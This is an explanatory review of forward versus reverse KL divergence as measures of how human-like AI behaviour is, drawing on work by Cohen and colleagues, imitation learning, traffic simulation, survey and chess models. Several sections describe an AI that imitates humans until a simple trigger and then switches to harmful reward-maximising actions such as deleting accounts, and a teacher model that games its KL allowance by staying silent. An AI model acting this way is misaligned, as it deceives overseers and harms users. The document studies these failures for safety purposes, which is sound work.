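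Cohen and colleagues show how much a model's uncertainty can lower the score. A finite reverse KL gives a guarantee when the evaluator knows a trusted policy exactly, but that guarantee disappears when a human model replaces the policy.

Their first result, Proposition 1, can be shown with only two outcomes. Suppose the trusted staff never delete an account, but the human model gives deletion a probability of 0.5%, and the AI deletes 0.5% of accounts. The AI's reverse KL from the model is zero because the two match exactly. The model also fits the staff well, with a KL(staff‖model) of −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats. Yet the AI's reverse KL from the staff is infinite, because the AI sometimes deletes accounts and the staff never do.

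The same argument shows in general that two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. For any ε above zero, let the staff delete with probability zero, and let both the model and the AI delete with probability ε/2, or 1/2 if ε is greater than 1. The staff's and the AI's KL divergences from the model are then both at most ε, but the AI's divergence from the staff is infinite.

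The problem comes from training the human model with one direction of KL and scoring the AI with the other. Training on human records lowers the forward direction, KL(human‖model), which adds only a small penalty when the model gives a little probability to actions humans never take. Scoring the AI against this model with reverse KL can then give those actions a small penalty instead of an infinite one.

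#### Why more records may not help

Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that this can happen even with a very large number of records. The theorem concerns an idealised human model called a Bayesian imitator, which includes every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express. Each program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. As records arrive, the imitator shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them best.

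Suppose staff have handled 999,999 requests and never deleted an account. One hypothesis is that they will carry on as before, and another is that they will do so only until request one million, then delete every account. Both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so the records don't change their relative weight. The second needs a slightly longer program. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and it still has that share when request one million arrives.

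Every other hypothesis about the staff has a similar variant. Together, the variants hold at least about a millionth of the total weight, so the imitator gives at least that probability to a sudden switch to deleting everything. An AI that makes this switch has an infinite reverse KL from the staff's real policy, but its total reverse KL from the imitator is at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, no matter how many accounts it deletes afterwards. Over the next million requests, that is an average of 0.000014 nats per request.

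In the theorem, the AI switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The extra program length has to cover descriptions of the reward and the event that triggers the switch, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a small constant. The proof gives a limit of ln 2, or about 0.69, nats per extra bit. The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the limit about twice as high.

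The number of records does not appear in this limit. More records help only by using up simple events that could trigger a switch, and new simple events keep arriving, such as the one-millionth request, then the two-millionth, then the ten-millionth. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

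An AI can also wait for such an event. If it copies the human model until then, its reverse KL stays at zero, and the whole allowance is available for the switch.

#### The silent teacher

The experiment with Mixtral tests part of this argument. A teacher allowed a reverse KL of 10 or 20 nats from the original Mixtral learned to stay silent. The original Mixtral was only a model of how people write, so it may have overestimated how often a human teacher would do this. With 10 nats, the teacher could always do something that Mixtral does in one of every 22,000 transcripts, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, that teacher's reverse KL from real people was more than 10 nats, although its reverse KL from Mixtral was at most 10. They did not count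 such conversations in Mixtral's training data, so the size of the error is unknown.

The teacher with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the same number of tokens. Like the silence, this change incurred little KL penalty, most of it at the start.

The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgements in full, including which teacher was more complex or unpredictable.

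| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. A larger KL allowance made the teacher worse and simpler, as the theory would suggest. The researchers excluded one of the four teachers trained with 10 nats from the comparison because it earned much less reward than the others.

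The experiment supports the claim that an AI can exploit simple behaviour that its human model fails to rule out. It does not test another step in the theory, that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple, but Cohen and colleagues point out that its simplicity is not due to earning a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem describes an unrealistic learning method, since no computer could consider every possible program. In the abstract of the published version, they say the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They argue that the result is still a warning, because the idealised imitator fails because it is careful and open-minded, and developers might expect a more careful model to be safer. The theorem does not show how large the error is for any particular human model.

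### Human models that ask for help

An evaluator worried about scores that are too low could use a human model that deliberately underestimates human probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such a model, an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain.

The imitator starts with a weighted list of possible human policies and updates the weights as it observes the human's actions. At each step, it ranks the policies by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A policy counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human with the remaining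 probability.

In an invented example, three policies are still plausible for the refund staff.

| | Refund | Ask for a receipt | Escalate | Delete the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Third policy | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lowest probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.84, so the imitator asks for help 16% of the time. It never deletes an account, because two of the plausible policies give that action zero probability.

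The later paper by Cohen and colleagues uses these minimums as the reference for reverse KL. If the true human policy is in the plausible set, no minimum can be higher than the true human probability. Lowering the human probability can only raise the score, because it is in the denominator, so the measured reverse KL is never lower than the true one. Any action that the humans would never take makes the measured score infinite.

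The disadvantage is that the score may be much too high. If the first policy in the table is the true one, an AI that copies it exactly scores 0.175 nats instead of zero. If the second policy is true, an exact copy has an infinite score, because the other two policies give zero probability to deletions that the staff sometimes make. At the extreme, the plausible policies differ so much that every action has a minimum probability of zero, and every AI gets an infinite score. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting a deployed AI ask a human instead of acting. An evaluator could similarly treat a high score as a reason to collect more human records for that situation.

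#### How often it asks

The imitator has to learn quickly enough for its questions to become rare. In the earlier paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected total, so the imitator may keep asking for ever but must do so less and less often. They also prove that its total reverse KL from the human grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step approaches zero. This second result assumes that the true policy stays in the plausible set and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

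They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each recommendation, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million possible policies for the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which call for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

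The proven limit is far weaker than this result. For the travel agent, with α = 10^(−14) and equal starting weights for all the policies, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ on the total, which is too large to be useful over 32,768 steps. The example is also favourable, because the true policy is on the list and the agent's choices follow a simple pattern.

Real people may not match any policy on the list, and the guarantee does not cover that case. Cohen and colleagues accept that some mismatch between a computer model and a human is inevitable. They prove that the chance of the true policy ever leaving the plausible set is at most α divided by that policy's starting weight, so the designer has to set α well below that weight. But nobody knows the weight, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it.

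#### The cost of considering many policies

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presented this imitator as a way to prevent a learned model from behaving well only until it has a chance to do harm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with a difficult case in which the imitator has many hypotheses about a human, only one of which is right, and faces a long series of decisions that could each be catastrophic. The wrong hypotheses might fail one at a time, so the imitator could need a separate question to eliminate each one.

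michaelcohen agreed that the number of questions could be this high in the worst case, and that his proven limit was higher still. But he thought the case unrealistic, because most wrong hypotheses would make different predictions early on, and a single observation could eliminate many of them.

They also disagreed about how many harmful hypotheses might start with more weight than the true one. Christiano thought a faithful description of a human could easily need 100 more bits than a harmful imitation, which would make the true hypothesis's starting weight 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times smaller. michaelcohen expected the true hypothesis to be simpler, because a harmful imitation has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano objected that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a much longer one and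 run it.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a different rule for a choice between two actions. The imitator acts only if the hypotheses that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than the total weight harmful hypotheses could have. Christiano accepted that if the human always acts the same way in the same situation, this rule would limit how many questions the imitator asks. He still saw three open problems. Harmful hypotheses might together start with vastly more weight than the true one. The rule could also need a lot of computation, because it requires running many hypotheses, while efficient systems tend to run one most of the time. And it might not be safe to wait for a human's answer if all the well-behaved systems stopped to ask at the same time.

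Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the set of plausible policies. They are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. Results from the door-opening task give a reason for doubt, because the ensembles that Rudner and colleagues tested were still too certain in situations without demonstrations.

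## Which direction do existing comparisons of AI and human behaviour use, and what have they found?

*Learning Priors of Human Motion With Vision Transformers* (Falqueto, Sanfeliu and colleagues, 2025) reports KL divergence in both directions. The researchers trained neural networks to predict which parts of an outdoor area pedestrians use, so that a robot could plan its route among them. Each network receives a map that labels every patch of ground as, for example, grass, stairs or a bicycle road, and returns a probability for each patch. The human data are the paths of pedestrians in 20 scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The researchers tested the networks on each scene after training them on the others.

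Their main score is forward KL, with the recorded distribution first. They point out that this score stays low in places where people rarely walk, which can hide bad predictions there, so they added reverse KL, which weights each patch by the network's prediction.

| Network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional network | 0.58 | 2.43 | 41.2 |
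| Vision transformer | 0.46 | 2.19 | 27.7 |
| Vision transformer trained with 75% of the map hidden | 0.34 | 2.19 | 45.8 |

Hiding most of the map during training clearly improved forward KL but did not change reverse KL. This suggests that the network got better at covering the places people go, but not at avoiding the places they don't. The evidence is weak because the reverse scores varied widely between scenes, with standard deviations of 1.50 and 1.84 for the two transformers. All the transformers were trained on squared error, so neither KL direction had the advantage of being the training goal.

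The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. The paper's version compares how many patches are busy or quiet but not where they are, so a network could score zero even if it put every crowd in the wrong place.

Falqueto and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent error comes from the videos, which may be too short to show everyone who uses an area. This matters more for reverse KL, because its penalty for predicting walkers where nobody walked during filming depends on the smoothing.

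*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports KL divergence in both directions between human-written and machine-generated text. It compares statistical estimates of how the two kinds of text behave in tests of detection software, and for scientific papers it finds an asymmetry rather than a complete separation. It swaps the names of the two directions, as some statistical work does, so "forward" means KL(machine‖human).

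### Training language models towards a target

In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to produce different kinds of answer in proportions they chose themselves. Their results therefore show how the scores behave, not how human-like the model is.

They compared forward KL, reverse KL, squared difference and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions to get a mixture M, then averages the KL divergence of each from M:

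JSD = ½ KL(target‖M) + ½ KL(model‖M).

Swapping the target and the model leaves the value unchanged. The value is always finite, because M gives some probability to every outcome that either distribution does.

In training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program sorts them into five categories. The reward for each answer depends on how often its category appeared (f) and how often it should have appeared (t). The table applies the paper's reward formulas to a group of 32 answers, where m is the average of t and f.

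| Category of the answer | Forward KL: t/f − 1 | Reverse KL: ln(t/f) | Jensen–Shannon: ½ ln(m/f) | Squared difference: t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 20%, appeared once | 5.40 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Target 20%, appeared 24 times | −0.73 | −1.32 | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| Target zero, appeared once | −1.00 | minus infinity | −0.35 | −0.03 |

Forward KL gives by far the largest reward for an answer the model gives too rarely. Reverse KL gives the heaviest penalty for an answer that appears too often, and the penalty is infinite if an answer with zero probability in the target appears even once. Training can't use an infinite penalty, so the researchers replaced the target's zeros with a small positive number when they trained on reverse KL. They note that the resulting reverse KL depends partly on the number they chose.

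#### Which score worked best?

In one experiment, every prompt had five correct answers, such as the names of the five oceans. One target distribution gave each answer a probability of 1/5. The other gave three of the answers 1/3 each and the remaining two zero. The table shows the results on new topics when the prompt listed the five answers. The middle columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target in nats, so lower is better.

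| Score used in training | Equal shares | Two answers excluded | Invalid answers, with two excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 0.147 | 3.1% |
| Reverse KL, smoothed target | 0.050 | 0.185 | 4.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.072 | 0.191 | 1.0% |
| Squared difference | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.8% |

Training on forward KL gave the closest match in both columns. It also gave the closest match when the researchers measured the result with reverse KL or squared difference, and when the prompt did not list the answers.

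However, the match covers only valid answers. When the model had to work out the five answers itself and two were excluded, 24% of its answers were not among the five after training on forward KL, compared with 10% after training on Jensen–Shannon.

The ranking changed when the model also had to solve problems correctly. The researchers asked it for mathematics solutions in a mixture of five human languages, and for programs in a mixture of five programming languages. They used two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems, each with two target mixtures. Reverse KL gave the closest match in five of the six cases, including all three whose targets excluded some languages. In those three, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was about 0.006 with reverse KL, compared with 0.022 to 0.095 with squared difference. Forward KL gave the closest match when the target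 was equal shares of the programming languages.

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues say their experiments do not show why the order changed. Some differences were also too small to interpret. With equal shares on the harder mathematics problems, all four scores gave results within 0.002 nats of each other. Matching a target also made the model 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than training on correctness alone.

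In some runs, a wanted language fell below 2% of answers. If every answer in a group is in the same language, they all get the same reward for matching the target. Training compares answers within a group, so nothing then pushes the model to use the missing language again. This happens whichever direction of KL the reward uses.

### What the Jensen–Shannon divergence conceals

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it can't show whether an AI fails to do things that humans do or does things that humans don't. For example, it is the same for an AI that never does something humans do 20% of the time as for an AI that 20% of the time does something humans never do, if both otherwise act in human proportions.

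| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a common human action | infinite | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| Adds an action humans never take | 0.223 | infinite | 0.075 |

An employer would care a great deal about the difference between omitting a polite greeting and adding an action that deletes a customer's account. The two KL scores distinguish the missing action from the added one.

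The Jensen–Shannon divergence also gives little weight to how unusual an action is. If humans never take an action and the AI takes it with probability q, that action adds ½ × q × ln 2, or about 0.35q, to the divergence. Under reverse KL, the amount it can add has no upper limit. In the refund example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.117 nats for the Narrow AI, which gives too many refunds; 0.075 for the Reckless AI, which deletes one account in five; and 0.003 for the Lapsing AI, which deletes one in a hundred. Forward KL ranks the three AIs in the same order, so an evaluator who chose the symmetric measure as a compromise would still rate the Reckless AI as more human-like than the Narrow AI.

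### MAUVE

An older measure of machine-generated text uses mixtures in a way that keeps both errors visible. In *MAUVE* (2021), Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues group similar passages of text into clusters, then compare how much human text and how much machine text falls into each. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses a single half-and-half mixture of the two distributions, whereas MAUVE uses mixtures in many different proportions. Each mixture gives one point on a curve, with the coordinates

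e^(−c × KL(machine‖mixture)) and e^(−c × KL(human‖mixture)),

where c is a constant that sets the scale. When the mixture is almost entirely human, KL(machine‖mixture) is close to reverse KL and the other divergence is close to zero. When the mixture is almost entirely machine text, KL(human‖mixture) is close to forward KL. One end of the curve therefore shows how much the machine writes that people would not, and the other shows how much human writing it leaves out.

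The same calculation works for actions. The next table uses mixtures near each end of the curve for two of the refund AIs.

| | KL(AI‖mixture), mixture 99% human | KL(human‖mixture), mixture 1% human |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | 0.383 | 0.709 |
| Reckless AI | 0.735 | 0.220 |

The Reckless AI's main error is in the left column and the Narrow AI's is in the right, as with the original KL scores. But the Reckless AI's true reverse KL is 1.342, and mixing in 1% of its own behaviour nearly halves it. With that mixture, no AI could score more than ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if it did nothing that humans do. The curve avoids infinite values but makes rare actions look less unusual.

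Pillutla and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which is larger when machine text is closer to human text. They found that the area rose with the size of the language model and agreed with people's judgements of the text. But the area is also symmetric, because swapping the human and machine distributions reflects the curve without changing the area under it. Only the curve shows which error is larger.

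### Simulated road users

Companies test self-driving software in simulated traffic, which is most useful when the simulated road users behave like real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's public competition to measure this similarity. Each entrant receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. From these versions, the organisers make histograms of nine quantities, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether there is a collision. They then calculate how probable the recorded traffic is under those histograms.

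This is a forward measure, because it scores real road users' behaviour by the probability the simulator gave it. It isn't exactly forward KL, because the organisers convert each average surprisal s into a likelihood, e^(−s), before averaging over scenes. A simulator that gives a real event almost no probability therefore scores near zero on that component instead of receiving an unbounded penalty.

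Montali and colleagues chose likelihood because they had only samples of traffic, not its true distribution. They rejected the collision rate as a test of realism because vehicles can avoid collisions by never moving. They found that their score rewards variety. A model scored 11% higher when it generated 32 different futures for each scene than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times.

The score can penalise extra collisions only lightly. Suppose a recorded car has no collision but crashes in 2 of its 32 simulations. The simulated probability of "no collision" is then 30/32, so the collision component falls by about 6%. The 2023 scoring gives double weight to collisions and to leaving the road, but the collision component still has only two-elevenths of the total weight, so this drop lowers the car's overall score by about 0.011.

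A simulator whose vehicles never collide may also receive a lower score for being too safe, as *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) notes. Montali and colleagues accept this because real traffic includes distracted drivers, and a simulator without them would be a poor test for a self-driving car. A simulator used for this purpose therefore needs to copy human mistakes.

By 2026, the leading entries scored well above those from the first competition. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a model called SMART-R1 at 0.7855 on the 2025 leaderboard. The best score in 2023 was 0.645, but the organisers have since changed the scoring, which may explain part of the difference.

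A driving model with a higher score can still collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Vehicles that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, with some human data to keep them human-like, scored 0.725 but collided less often.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper conflict. It introduces CRAFT, a program that looks one step ahead and steers an existing simulator away from actions likely to cause collisions, rule violations or unexplained stops. The table shows how CRAFT affected a simulator called CAT-K on 2% of the validation scenes.

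| | CAT-K alone | CAT-K with CRAFT | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.765 | 0.719 | – |
| Scenes with a collision | 15.7% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Scenes with a traffic-signal violation | 36.5% | 26.6% | 20.7% |
| Average distance from recorded paths, all 32 versions | 3.88 m | 3.55 m | – |
| Average distance from recorded paths, closest version | 1.99 m | 3.34 m | – |

CRAFT brought the rates of collisions and violations closer to those in recorded traffic, but the realism score fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps in the recordings, which come from a single car's sensors. In one scene, a driver slowed down, probably for something the sensors missed. CAT-K copied the braking, stopped in the middle of an empty road and scored 0.612, while CRAFT kept the car moving and scored 0.510.

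The distances in the table suggest a second reason. With CRAFT, the average version was slightly closer to the recorded paths than without it, but the closest of the 32 was much further away. This would happen if the 32 versions had become more alike, and a forward measure penalises lost variety. The part of the score based on speed and acceleration also fell the most, from 0.459 to 0.342. The paper's figures do not separate this effect from the effect of the incomplete recordings.

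Wang and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. CRAFT brought the distributions of speed and turning closer to those of real traffic, but made the distribution of distances between vehicles slightly less like that of real traffic. These comparisons pool all the moving vehicles, so a car that stops for no reason could offset one that fails to stop at a red light.

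### Answers to surveys

Two well-known comparisons of language models with survey respondents also use symmetric measures. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice polling questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. They used earth mover's distance along the scale of answers, so a difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" counts for less than one between "agree" and "strongly disagree". The gap between the models and the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

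In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare a model's survey answers with those of people in many countries. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

Both measures change when a model leaves out common opinions or gives opinions nobody holds, but neither shows which has happened. Suppose people split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree", and a model always answers "agree". Half the probability has to move by one step. The distance is the same if everyone answers "agree" and the model splits evenly. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of survey respondents would need to know which of these errors it makes. The fixed list of answers also prevents the model from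 giving a reply that no respondent could have given, so this kind of test provides little evidence of how it would discuss the same topics freely.

### Human moves in chess

The Maia models use millions of recorded human decisions from online chess to predict the move a person of a given strength will play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, the move Maia-3 predicted as most likely matched the person's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Allie, the previous best system, and 52.0% for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves at the time of writing.

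This measure doesn't use KL divergence and depends only on the model's most likely move. It can detect either error only when the error changes which move is most likely. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports "expected accuracy", the average probability the model gives to the human's move. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal of the human moves in nats. Perplexity is a forward measure, and on the same records it ranks models in the same order as cross-entropy. The table applies all three measures to the refund example.

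| | Top-action accuracy | Expected accuracy | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the staff | 60% | 46.0% | 2.46 |
| Narrow AI | 60% | 58.9% | 5.23 |
| Lapsing AI | 60% | 45.5% | 2.48 |
| Reckless AI | 60% | 36.8% | 3.07 |

Top-action accuracy is the same for all four, because each gives a refund more often than it does anything else. Expected accuracy is higher for the Narrow AI than for an exact copy of the staff, because it rises with the probability placed on the most common action. The exact copy scores best only on perplexity, and the Lapsing AI scores almost as well on that measure.

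The choice of positions also affects what a test can detect. The test set for Maia-3 leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left. This removes many of the blunders people make in a hurry, so the result is weak evidence about whether Maia-3 reproduces them.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that accuracy is a poor measure of a player's style because it penalises natural variation. They adapted Maia-2 to imitate each of 16 twentieth-century champions and compared the results using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they preferred to KL because it is symmetric and bounded. To calculate it, they reduced each move to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid and compared the share of moves in each square.

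Having the model search through possible continuations before moving cut its average accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but improved its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search may produce moves in the player's style even when they are not the exact moves played. They also warn that searching and compressing moves into a grid may simply have smoothed the distributions.

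The grid pools moves from all positions, so a model can match a champion's overall mix of moves while playing the wrong ones in most positions. The divergence was at most 0.069 between two sets of games by the same champion and at least 0.101 between games by different champions. So even with search, the average imitation was about as far from its champion as the two most similar champions were from each other.
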